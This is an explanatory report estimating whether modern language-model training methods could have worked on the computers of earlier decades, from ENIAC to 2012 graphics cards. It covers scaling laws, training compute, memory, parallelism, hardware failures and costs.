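# Could modern language model methods have worked on the computers of earlier decades?

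## The question and the quantities behind it

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. The models behind today's chatbots compute those probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through large amounts of text. Almost all of these networks use the Transformer, a design from 2017. By then electronic computers had existed for about seventy years, and the idea of predicting text statistically was nearly as old.

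Modern language models may have taken so long to arrive because nobody knew how to build them, or because no computer could have trained them even if somebody had. One way to separate these explanations is to imagine that researchers in 1950, 1975 or 2005 knew everything now known about training language models but had only their own computers, and to work out the best model they could have made. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an essay from the research group MIT FutureTech, argues that the efficiency of hardware was the binding limit for seventy years and that ideas were mostly ahead of it. By the blogger dynomight's arithmetic, the fastest supercomputer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2, the OpenAI model that first drew wide attention to large language models, in about six weeks. The two results seem to conflict but are compatible, because they answer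 different versions of the question.

### Versions of the question

Training a language model is a very different job from running a finished one, and only training is relevant to what people in an earlier decade could have made for themselves. Slashdot's *Software Engineer Runs Generative AI On 20-Year-Old PowerBook G4* describes a software engineer who ran Meta's Llama 2 on a 2005 laptop with a 1.5 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory, but the model had already been trained elsewhere. In the project described in Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026), a PDP-11 minicomputer with 32 KB of memory trained a tiny network in about five minutes.

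The choice of computer matters at least as much. This report measures computing in FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The supercomputer in dynomight's example is BlueGene/L, which IBM built for a nuclear weapons laboratory for $290 million and which reached 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s in November 2005. He estimates that training GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP and calculates that BlueGene/L could have done it in 41 days. That assumes the whole machine runs at its rated speed on a single job. At 25% of rated speed, the utilisation MIT FutureTech assumes for a supercomputer of 2012, the run takes more than five months.

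An ordinary laboratory had far less. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, on two GTX 580 graphics cards in five or six days. Two such cards running at full rated speed for six days would perform about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* estimates that, with no limit on spending, a three-month training run on the same type of card could have reached 10^26 FLOP, using 16 million cards costing about $5 billion. The two figures differ by a factor of about 60 million, though they are for the same chip in the same year.

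Some estimates also hold the model fixed and calculate what it would cost to train on different computers. MIT FutureTech assumes that a current frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and estimates that this would cost $12 billion on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012, and 9 billion trillion dollars on ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946. Those figures rule out training a model like Claude Opus in 1946, but they don't show whether a computer from 1946 or 1986 could have trained a smaller model that was still useful.

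The answer also depends on whether today's text goes back in time along with today's methods. If it does, only the hardware limits the result. Otherwise, the limit is either the hardware or the text available in the period, whichever is more restrictive. A reader of dynomight's post doubted that anyone in 2005 could have gathered the 40 GB of web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. MIT FutureTech argues more generally that text on the scale of the internet requires an internet and many people with cheap computers to write on it, and that turning library books into machine-readable text requires good character recognition, which itself took computing to develop.

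### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, so a token there averages about 0.7 of a word, or a little over four characters. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its network. During training, the model is given a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats the process with the next stretch.

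The measure of success is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to the true next tokens, given the text before each one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", then gives "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91, so the loss is 2.61. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, here about 13.6, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens. If a better model raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.2 and kept the others the same, the loss would fall to 1.84 and the perplexity to 6.3.

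Loss is a good measure for comparing decades because it can be calculated for any model that predicts text, however weak. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a shared measure of progress between AI companies and published OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised two objections that also apply to historical comparisons. First, scores depend on the test text and the tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens), so numbers from different model families are not directly comparable. Second, loss reflects only the initial training on text. OpenAI's figures showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training had made the newer model far more useful. An estimate of the loss an old machine could have reached therefore describes only the raw predictor,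 before any further training to turn it into an assistant.

### What training and running cost

For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore uses about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes.

Training needs that forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly count 6N FLOP per training token, and for D tokens the training compute C is

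C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule leaves out the computation that grows with the length of text the model looks back over. Kaplan and colleagues judged that part small as long as the network's width (how many numbers it carries forward for each token) is well above a twelfth of that length. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counts the operations in more detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Its totals are 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's, which is close enough for this report.

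Put together, the two rules mean that training a model costs as much as having it write three times its own training text.

### The scaling law

A budget of C leaves a choice open: a large model that reads little, or a small one that reads a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted the resulting losses with a formula, a scaling law:

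L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since no one can foresee every word of a text. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for learning from only D tokens in a limited number of training steps. The constants come from the fit. With exponents of about 0.35, using ten times as many parameters or ten times as much text cuts the corresponding penalty to a little under half.

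With C fixed, increasing N means decreasing D. The best split occurs when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, because shifting a little of the budget either way then gains nothing. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/a) for any budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this derivation and notes that exponents near 0.35, with B about 2.85 times A, give 20 tokens per parameter.

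That 20-to-1 rule overturned earlier advice. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. Hoffmann and colleagues summarised this as 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. They found instead that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher on nearly every task, with 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

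Later work has kept Hoffmann and colleagues' rule but corrected their explanation of why it differs from Kaplan and colleagues' rule. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) instead attributes it to leaving the network's last layer out of the FLOP count, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and insufficient tuning. It also describes a parallel study, Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), which recovered Hoffmann's growth rate using models with at most 5 million parameters, trained on at most 530 million tokens. This is useful here because models trained on old machines would also have been small.

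There was an error in the published constants as well. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best ratio by three methods, and the formula, taken at face value, called for about 70 tokens per parameter where the other two gave about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and refitted them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed constants made matters worse. The refit gives

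L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and a ratio of about 20, in line with the other two methods.

The figure of 20 training tokens per parameter depends on the training text and how it is tokenized. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found 10 to 12 on newer, more carefully filtered web text. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the stable quantity is bytes of text per parameter, so anyone who shrank the vocabulary to fit an old computer's memory should match bytes (roughly 80 per parameter, at four characters a token) rather than tokens.

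The exact ratio of tokens to parameters matters little. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) estimated from Hoffmann's curves that missing it by a factor of two in either direction raises loss by about 0.3%, and by a factor of ten about 3%. Developers now exceed the ratio on purpose, because a small model trained for longer takes less computation to run afterwards. Llama 3 8B had about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A laboratory in 1995 that wanted to use its model on ordinary office machines would have had the same reason to train a small model for longer.

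### A budget of 10^18 FLOP

A training budget of 10^18 FLOP is a bit less than the ceiling for AlexNet's two graphics cards. Setting D = 20N in the rule for training compute gives 120 × N² = 10^18, so N is about 91 million parameters and D is about 1.8 billion tokens, or roughly 1.3 billion words. The refitted formula gives the loss for this model, shown here beside the loss it gives for Chinchilla.

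| | 10^18 FLOP | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Parameters | 91 million | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.8 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for size | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Loss | 3.49 | 1.97 |
| Perplexity | 33 | 7 |

The dispute over the constants makes little difference at this budget. Hoffmann's original constants give a loss of 3.45 and a best ratio of about 19, and their error grows only as the budget increases.

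At 4.2 characters per token, a loss of 3.49 is about 1.2 bits per character, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. The same conversion gives 0.68 for Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.667 on one collection of web text, so the conversion is not far off. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess passages letter by letter. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he concluded that ordinary literary English carries something like one bit per letter for a reader who knows the preceding hundred letters. Using statistics over at most eight letters, he got 2.3 bits. His alphabet had no capitals or punctuation, so the comparison is loose, but the 91-million-parameter model's 1.2 bits is much closer to his figure from human guesses than to his figure from letter statistics.

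Running that model takes 1.8 × 10^8 FLOP per token. ENIAC ran at 500 FLOP/s and could not have stored the model's parameters. If it could have, it would have needed about four days to run the model for one token and 63 million years to complete the training run.

The loss figure is uncertain because 1.8 billion tokens is below the range of Hoffmann's runs, which started at 5 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues also reported that their formula fits worse below 10^21 FLOP and that projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones. It is somewhat reassuring that Kaplan's separate law, which is based on models as small as 768 parameters, gives a loss of about 3.3 for the same budget on other text. Hoffmann's formula fails for much smaller models, so its constants shouldn't be used for a machine of the 1950s. At 10,000 parameters, the size penalty alone is nearly 20, while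 guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan's vocabulary would give a loss of only 10.8.

The constants also describe the methods of 2022. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI plotted those losses against dates, not against training FLOP as Raschka would have liked, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from more compute. If much of it came from better methods, a model trained with 2026 methods might reach a loss below 3.49 with the same 10^18 FLOP.

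### What "today's methods" would add to each decade

The later the decade, the less its researchers would have needed to be told about modern methods. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon already treated English as a process that chooses each symbol with probabilities that depend on the ones before. To produce samples by hand, he opened a book at random, picked a word, read on from another page until that word appeared, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the process. One sample contained the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He stopped at pairs of words because going further would have taken enormous labour.

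Computers later took over the counting from people. An n-gram model is a table of how often each run of n words occurs, and it needs no neural network. IBM's translation system Candide, begun in 1988, used such counts from the records of the Canadian parliament. The weakness of these models is that most long runs of words never occur in any given corpus, so the table has no counts for them.

Neural networks had been developing separately. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a single artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing networks with several layers by 1962. He lacked a practical way to train them, which backpropagation, the backward pass described above, provides. MIT FutureTech points out that several people found early versions of the method before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. Bringing today's methods to the 1950s or 1960s would therefore include introducing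 the basic technique for training a deep network, which researchers already had by 1990.

In that year Jeffrey Elman proposed predicting text with a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. This summary quickly loses earlier information. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, which adds memory cells that can hold information for much longer. In the 2000s Yoshua Bengio and others built neural language models that learned a list of numbers for each word, so that what the model learned about one word carried over to similar ones. The Transformer of 2017 replaced the running summary with direct access from each position in a passage to all earlier positions, which also allows a computer to process the whole passage at once during training.

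A laboratory in 2005 thus had backpropagation, the LSTM and the beginnings of neural language modelling. According to dynomight, it lacked the Transformer, the Adam optimiser (a better rule for updating the parameters), layer normalisation, learning-rate schedules and modern tokenizers. Researchers learned how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text only after all of these had been developed. In 2020, OpenAI still trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

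## What computers of each decade could deliver

Even if a laboratory in 1977 had known today's methods, its computer's arithmetic speed and memory would have limited what it could train. In a machine with thousands of processors, the speed at which they exchange results matters too. The table covers leading machines from 1946 to 2012, with prices not adjusted for inflation. Rated speed is the hardware's maximum. Benchmark speed is what the machine reached on Linpack, a standard test of solving a large set of linear equations.

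| Year | Machine | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Benchmark speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | 500 | – | 20 ten-digit numbers | $487,000 |
| 1977 | Cray-1A | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 8 MB | $8.86 million |
| 1985 | Cray-2 | 1.95 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^9 | 2 GB | $12–20 million |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.8 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 594 GB | part of a $900 million programme |
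| 2002 | Earth Simulator | 4.1 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^13 | 10 TB | 60 billion yen |
| 2005 | BlueGene/L | 3.7 × 10^14 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32 TB | part of a $290 million contract for two machines |
| 2012 | Titan | 2.7 × 10^16 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 710 TB | $97 million |

ENIAC had no floating-point arithmetic, so MIT FutureTech's figure of 500 FLOP/s for it is a conversion. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) gives 0.2 milliseconds for an addition and 2.6 milliseconds for a multiplication of two ten-digit numbers. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in a neural network, therefore took 2.8 milliseconds. Counting each step as two operations, that is about 700 operations per second, so 500 is reasonable.

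The Cray-1A details come from *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*, by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, which installed the machine in 1977. Cray Research promoted the Cray-2 largely on its memory of 256 million 64-bit words. The Cray-2's price comes from the Computer History Museum's *Cray-2 CPU and cooling tower*. Mattson and Henry's *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* explains that Intel built ASCI Red from 9,216 PC processors to simulate nuclear weapons. Some sources give ASCI Red's memory as 1.2 TB, but Sandia National Laboratories, which ran the machine, attributes that figure to a later upgrade.

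The last three machines each led TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking by Linpack speed. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese climate computer, was almost five times as fast as the previous leader, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. BlueGene/L had doubled in size in the six months before TOP500's *November 2005* list (2005). Parallel.ru (2005) lists its rated speed and 131,072 processors. Dice Insights' *Titan Tops TOP500 Supercomputing List* (2012) gives Titan's exact speeds.

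Rated speed grew by a factor of about 170 million in the 35 years from the Cray-1A to Titan, doubling roughly every 15 months. The price grew by a factor of only 11, before adjusting for inflation.

Personal computers started later and from much lower speeds. Nobody had one in 1946, and those of 1977 had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic.

| Year | Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Kind of figure | Typical memory |
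|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | IBM PC with 8087 arithmetic chip | 1.2 × 10^4 | Linpack, untuned | up to 640 KB |
| 1993 | Gateway 2000 with 66 MHz 486 chip | 2.4 × 10^6 | Linpack, untuned | 4–16 MB |
| 1997 | PC with 200 MHz Pentium Pro | 2 × 10^8 | rated | 16–64 MB |
| 2005 | PowerBook G4 laptop, 1.5 GHz | 1.2 × 10^10 | rated, 32-bit | 1 GB |
| 2012 | GTX 580 graphics card | 1.6 × 10^12 | rated, 32-bit | 3 GB |

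The change from untuned to rated speeds exaggerates the jump between 1993 and 1997. Still, a Pentium Pro had a higher rated speed than the Cray-1A that NCAR had bought about twenty years earlier for nearly $9 million. The GTX 580 came close to ASCI Red's rated speed about fifteen years later, though with less precise arithmetic.

### Rated speed, benchmark speed and utilisation

A computer's rated speed is calculated rather than measured. The Cray-1A's clock ticked 80 million times a second, and the machine could complete one multiplication and one addition per tick, so its rated speed was 160 million FLOP/s. Dongarra (1993), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, compares rated speed to the speed of light because no program can exceed it.

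How close a program comes to a computer's rated speed depends heavily on how it is written. Dongarra lists the Cray-1S, which had the same rated speed as the Cray-1A, at 27 million FLOP/s when it solved 100 equations with a standard program that nobody was allowed to change. With an older compiler, the same test had run at only 12 million FLOP/s in 1983. With 1,000 equations and code tuned for the machine, the speed rose to 110 million FLOP/s, or 69% of the rated speed.

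The size of the problem matters even more on a machine with many processors. Intel's Delta had 512 processors and a rated speed of 20 billion FLOP/s. It reached 446 million FLOP/s, about 2% of its rated speed, when solving 1,000 equations, and 13.9 billion, or 68%, when solving 25,000. In the smaller problem, each processor had so little arithmetic to do that it spent most of its time waiting for the others.

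The supercomputers in the table reached between 65% (Titan) and 88% (the Earth Simulator) of their rated speeds on large Linpack problems. Transformer training also spends most of its time multiplying large matrices, but it is harder to run at full speed because the processors have to exchange results after every layer. Utilisation, the share of rated speed that a training run achieves, is therefore usually lower than the Linpack share. MIT FutureTech assumes 40% for current chips and 25% for Titan. Its only support for the 25% is that Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 judged it reasonable.

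Dynomight's figure of 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s for BlueGene/L is the machine's benchmark speed, which is lower than its rated speed. Training GPT-2 at 25% of the rated speed would take about four months. Using 25% of the benchmark speed instead gives an estimate of five months or more.

### What has to fit in memory

Training a network takes several times as much memory as storing its parameters. For each parameter, the program stores its value and its gradient, which the backward pass computes. The Adam optimiser adds two more numbers, running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second so that parameters with small gradients still move at a useful pace. At 32-bit precision, each of these four numbers takes 4 bytes, for a total of 16 bytes per parameter.

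Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each parameter. It needs 8 bytes of memory per parameter, or little more than 4 if the program updates each layer as soon as it has that layer's gradients and then discards them. But Transformers usually learn much more slowly with plain gradient descent than with Adam.

The program must also store the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. Their size depends on how much text the program handles at once. A programmer can reduce it by using shorter passages, or by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. Recomputing requires one extra forward pass, which adds a third to the arithmetic.

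The Cray-1A worked in 64-bit words, so Adam would have needed four words, or 32 bytes, per parameter. Its memory of one million words could have held about 250,000 parameters, with no room left for activations. The Cray-2 could have held 67 million parameters by the same count. ENIAC could store twenty numbers, which would have been enough for five parameters, but it also needed that storage for arithmetic.

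A program can exceed these limits by keeping most of the numbers on disk and fetching them layer by layer. NCAR's Cray-1A had 16 disk drives, each of which could transfer 4.5 MB per second. Training a model of one million parameters requires 32 MB of data for its parameters, which a single drive could read and write once in about 14 seconds. If the program processes 10,000 tokens between updates, the arithmetic takes about nine minutes at the machine's benchmark speed. The disk traffic would therefore slow training by only a few per cent, although writing such a program would have taken considerable skill. Most of the later supercomputers had plenty of memory, and their arithmetic speed limited what they could train.

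### Number formats

Computers store a number with a fractional part as a sign, a string of digits and an exponent. A 64-bit number has about 16 decimal digits and a 32-bit number about 7. Scientists who simulated weather or explosions wanted 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained with much less precise numbers because each gradient comes from a small sample of text, and the sampling error is usually far larger than the rounding error. Developers now do most training arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which have two or three digits in the most common format, and some with 8-bit numbers. They typically also keep a more precise copy of the parameters, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit parameter.

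Shorter numbers save memory and network traffic on any computer, but they speed up arithmetic only on chips designed to take advantage of them. In Dongarra's list, Thinking Machines' CM-200 ran Linpack at 9.0 billion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 18.5 billion in 32-bit, while Fujitsu's AP1000 was only about 50% faster in 32-bit. The GTX 580 is eight times as fast in 32-bit as in 64-bit because it was built for games. The Cray-1A had only 64-bit arithmetic, so shorter numbers would not have made it calculate faster.

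NVIDIA's H100, the data-centre chip in MIT FutureTech's estimate for today, is rated at 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about fifteen times its 64-bit rate of 6.7 × 10^13. That gain depends on circuits that nobody had built in 1985. A laboratory that knew about 16-bit training then could have packed four 16-bit numbers into each word of a Cray-2, but would have needed extra operations to unpack them.

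### Spreading a billion parameters over BlueGene/L

BlueGene/L shows how these limits interact. Each of its 65,536 nodes had two processors, 512 MB of memory and a rated speed of 5.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Suppose engineers in 2005 had wanted to train a 20-layer Transformer that passes 2,048 numbers per token from each layer to the next. A standard layer of this size has 12 × 2,048² parameters, so the network would have about one billion.

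With Adam, the parameters take 16 GB, about thirty times what one node could hold. Spread over a group of 64 nodes, they take 250 MB per node. Each layer produces roughly 16 lists of 2,048 numbers per token, so storing all the activations for a passage of 1,024 tokens would take another 2.7 GB. Storing only the inputs to the layers takes 168 MB, which fits on each node even if every node in the group keeps its own copy. The whole machine then has room for 1,024 complete copies of the model, one per group.

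In tensor parallelism, each node in a group holds one sixty-fourth of every layer and calculates its part of that layer's output. The group must then add up the parts before any node can start on the next layer. Each sum involves 1,024 × 2,048 numbers, or 8.4 MB, and a node sends about twice that much to complete it. Each layer needs two sums in the forward pass, two in the backward pass and two for the recomputation, so a node sends about 2 GB in total for each passage. A link between neighbouring nodes carried 175 MB per second in each direction, so sending this data over a single link takes about 11 seconds. The node's share of the arithmetic takes about 30 seconds at benchmark speed.

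Each group processes a different passage, and then all the groups average their gradients so that every copy of the model receives the same update. This method, called data parallelism, needs much less traffic. Each node has 62.5 MB of gradients and sends about twice that amount, which takes 0.7 seconds.

One update, covering about a million tokens, thus takes about 42 seconds. At full rated speed, with no recomputation or waiting, it would take 17 seconds, so utilisation is about 41%. That estimate is somewhat high because it ignores the arithmetic that grows with passage length and assumes that messages never queue for the same link, although it also leaves five of each node's six links idle. MIT FutureTech's 25% seems a sensible working figure for a machine of this kind. BlueGene/L's memory and network would not have prevented the run.

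Another way to divide a model is to put different layers on different nodes and pass each passage of text through them in order. This method, called pipeline parallelism, moves only the numbers that pass from one node's last layer to the next node's first. However, the later nodes are idle until the first passage reaches them, and the early ones run out of work before the end. With p stages and m passages per update, nodes are idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For 20 stages, that is 49% with 20 passages and 9% with 200.

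### Why slow links cap model size

Adding copies of the model is the most efficient way to use more processors, but each copy adds text to every update, and beyond a certain amount, more text hardly improves the update. Any further processors have to share the existing copies, so each multiplies a smaller piece of the layer, while the sums they exchange stay the same size. Eventually the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, and adding processors gives almost no extra speed. Dongarra's results for the Delta show the same effect on a fixed problem, where 512 processors solved 1,000 equations only about 15 times as fast as one.

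A larger model has more arithmetic in each layer, so it can keep more processors busy. But it also takes far more computing to train, and the number of processors needed to finish in a reasonable time grows faster than the number the links between them can support. With slower links, the number needed exceeds the number supported at a smaller model size.

Old supercomputers had faster networks relative to their computing speed than today's machines do, because arithmetic has sped up much more than communication. A node of ASCI Red could exchange 800 MB per second with its neighbour, counting both directions, and perform 400 million FLOP/s, which is 2 bytes per operation. One of BlueGene/L's links offered 0.06 bytes per operation. An H100 communicating with another machine over the 100 GB/s connection in Epoch AI's example has 0.0001, about 20,000 times less than ASCI Red. Today's 16-bit numbers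 are a quarter as long as ASCI Red's, which reduces the effective gap to about 5,000 times.

Even networks of ordinary workstations could run at most of their rated speed on a large enough task. Dongarra lists eight IBM RS/6000 workstations that together reached 27% of their rated speed when solving 1,000 equations and 69% when solving 10,000.

### A run on 16 million graphics cards

Epoch AI's estimate of 10^26 FLOP for 2012 comes from a simulation that splits a model as far as possible. It assumes GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory, eight to a machine, which exchange 8 GB per second within a machine and 1 GB per second between machines. Epoch AI guessed some of the inputs, including a delay of 5 microseconds per message and a maximum sustained speed of 85% of a card's rated speed.

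The simulator searches for the best way to divide a training run of a given size and reports the resulting utilisation. Epoch AI counts a run as feasible if the cards keep at least 80% of the best utilisation they can achieve. A three-month run reaches that limit at 10^26 FLOP, using about 16 million cards. Larger runs are conceivable but increasingly inefficient, because the additional cards spend more and more of their time communicating. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports the same pattern among newer chips, with the older V100 losing efficiency at smaller runs than the A100 and H100.

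In the best plan for the largest layers, 1,024 copies of the model run in parallel. Each copy is a pipeline of 32 stages, with 512 cards sharing every layer in a stage, so a copy uses 16,384 cards. By the 20-to-1 rule, a budget of 10^26 FLOP suits a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters. The model fits in memory, because each card holds only 56 million parameters, which take up 0.9 GB with Adam.

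The division of layers is more doubtful. Developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a machine of eight cards, where the links are fast, and Epoch AI describes this as the most efficient arrangement. Spreading a layer over 512 cards means that 64 machines must repeatedly add up their results over the slower network, so the guessed message delay matters a great deal. However, the old cards had faster links relative to their arithmetic speed than modern cards do. An H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about 630 times as fast as a GTX 580 does 32-bit arithmetic, but its links are only about 100 times as fast.

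The estimated $5 billion covers the cards, at roughly $300 each, but not the two million host computers, the network or the electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost about $400 million. At 244 watts each, the old cards alone would draw about 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Epoch AI deliberately ignored cost, so its result is best read as a technical upper limit for the chips of 2012, well above anything a laboratory could have ordered.

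### Failures during long runs

A training run of several months needs hardware that keeps working throughout, or a way to resume after a breakdown. ENIAC would have had trouble with such a run. Weik describes long stoppages and short error-free periods during its first years at the Army's proving ground, and much better conditions by early 1949. NCAR's CDC 7600 failed at least once a day and often four or five times. NCAR's next machine, the Cray-1A, ran for several days at a time, and disks caused most of its failures.

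A long run can survive failures by saving its state at intervals and restarting from the last saved copy. The interval should balance the time spent saving against the work repeated after each failure. The best interval is roughly the square root of 2 × S × F, where S is the time it takes to save and F is the average time between failures. For ASCI Red, Mattson and Henry give a target of more than 50 hours between failures for a single program and about five minutes to save the entire memory. With 50 hours and five minutes, the best interval is about 2.9 hours, and saving and repeated work together take about 6% of the machine's time.

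Training would have lost less than that, because it needs to save only the parameters and Adam's two averages. For a model of one billion parameters, these take up 12 GB. ASCI Red's two disk systems could have written that in about six seconds, which brings the loss below 1%. Failures on a well-designed supercomputer of the 1990s would therefore have been a nuisance but no real obstacle to a long run.

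Memory errors can also go unnoticed. The Cray-2 and ASCI Red both stored eight extra bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single wrong bit. Gaming cards such as the GTX 580 have no such protection, so a flipped bit can spoil an update to the model's weights.

Breakdowns also become more frequent as the number of parts grows. If a GTX 580 lasted five years on average, one card in a set of 16 million would fail about every nine seconds. Each of the 1,024 copies of the model would lose a card every 2.7 hours, so the run would have to continue while some copies were under repair. The inputs that Epoch AI lists for its simulator don't account for these failures.

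### The cost of 10^26 FLOP

MIT FutureTech's estimates of what 10^26 FLOP would cost, in 2026 dollars, rest on these inputs:

| | ENIAC | Titan | H100 chips today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $487,000 | $97 million | rent of $1.50 per chip-hour |
| Working life | 9 years | 7 years | – |
| Power | 150 kW at $0.02 per kWh | 8,200 kW at $0.06 per kWh | in the rent |
| Rated speed (FLOP/s) | 500 | 2.7 × 10^16 | 9.9 × 10^14 per chip |
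| Utilisation | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP | $9 billion trillion | $12 billion | $105 million |

Nine years of electricity add about $237,000 to ENIAC's purchase price, for a total of $724,000. Running without a break, the machine would perform 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP in that time. Dividing the total by this number gives the cost per FLOP. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would cost $8.6 × 10^21, after multiplying by 16.93 for inflation. The true cost would be higher because ENIAC had stoppages.

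The post gives the fall in cost from ENIAC to Titan as 719 trillion-fold, but the correct figure from its own inputs is 719 billion-fold. Its figure for the fall from Titan to today, 114-fold, is correct. The first fall is therefore about 6 billion times as large as the second, not the 6 trillion given in the post.

The slip affects one of the post's conclusions. MIT FutureTech assumes that investment in computing for machine learning grew 1.5 times per year from 1946 to 2012, or about 420 billion-fold in total. It concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment. With the corrected figure, efficiency grew only 1.7 times as much, so the two contributed about equally. The period after 2012 still differs, because investment has since grown several million times as much as efficiency. The correction weakens the post's case that inefficient hardware held back AI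 but does not refute it.

The 114-fold fall since 2012 also compares Titan's speed on 64-bit numbers with the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. If the H100 used 64-bit numbers, it would run at about a fifteenth of the speed, and the fall would be only about eightfold. Most of the apparent improvement since Titan thus comes from building chips for less precise numbers that are adequate for neural networks.

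A developer in 2012 would have had to spend more than $12 billion, because that figure includes only the run's share of each machine's seven-year life. Finishing in three months would have required about 1,900 Titans, which would have cost $185 billion to buy. Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for the same amount of training is much lower mainly because gaming cards were cheap. Per unit of rated speed, a GTX 580 cost about one-nineteenth as much as Titan, though that compares a bare card doing 32-bit arithmetic with a complete supercomputer doing 64-bit.

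## How much computing today's methods save

AlexNet's two graphics cards could have delivered about 10^18 FLOP in a week. The quality of the language model they could have trained with that much compute depends on the training method. Researchers compare two methods by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better one cuts the training compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^19, the gain is 10. A run's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain, or the amount the old method would have needed to do as well.

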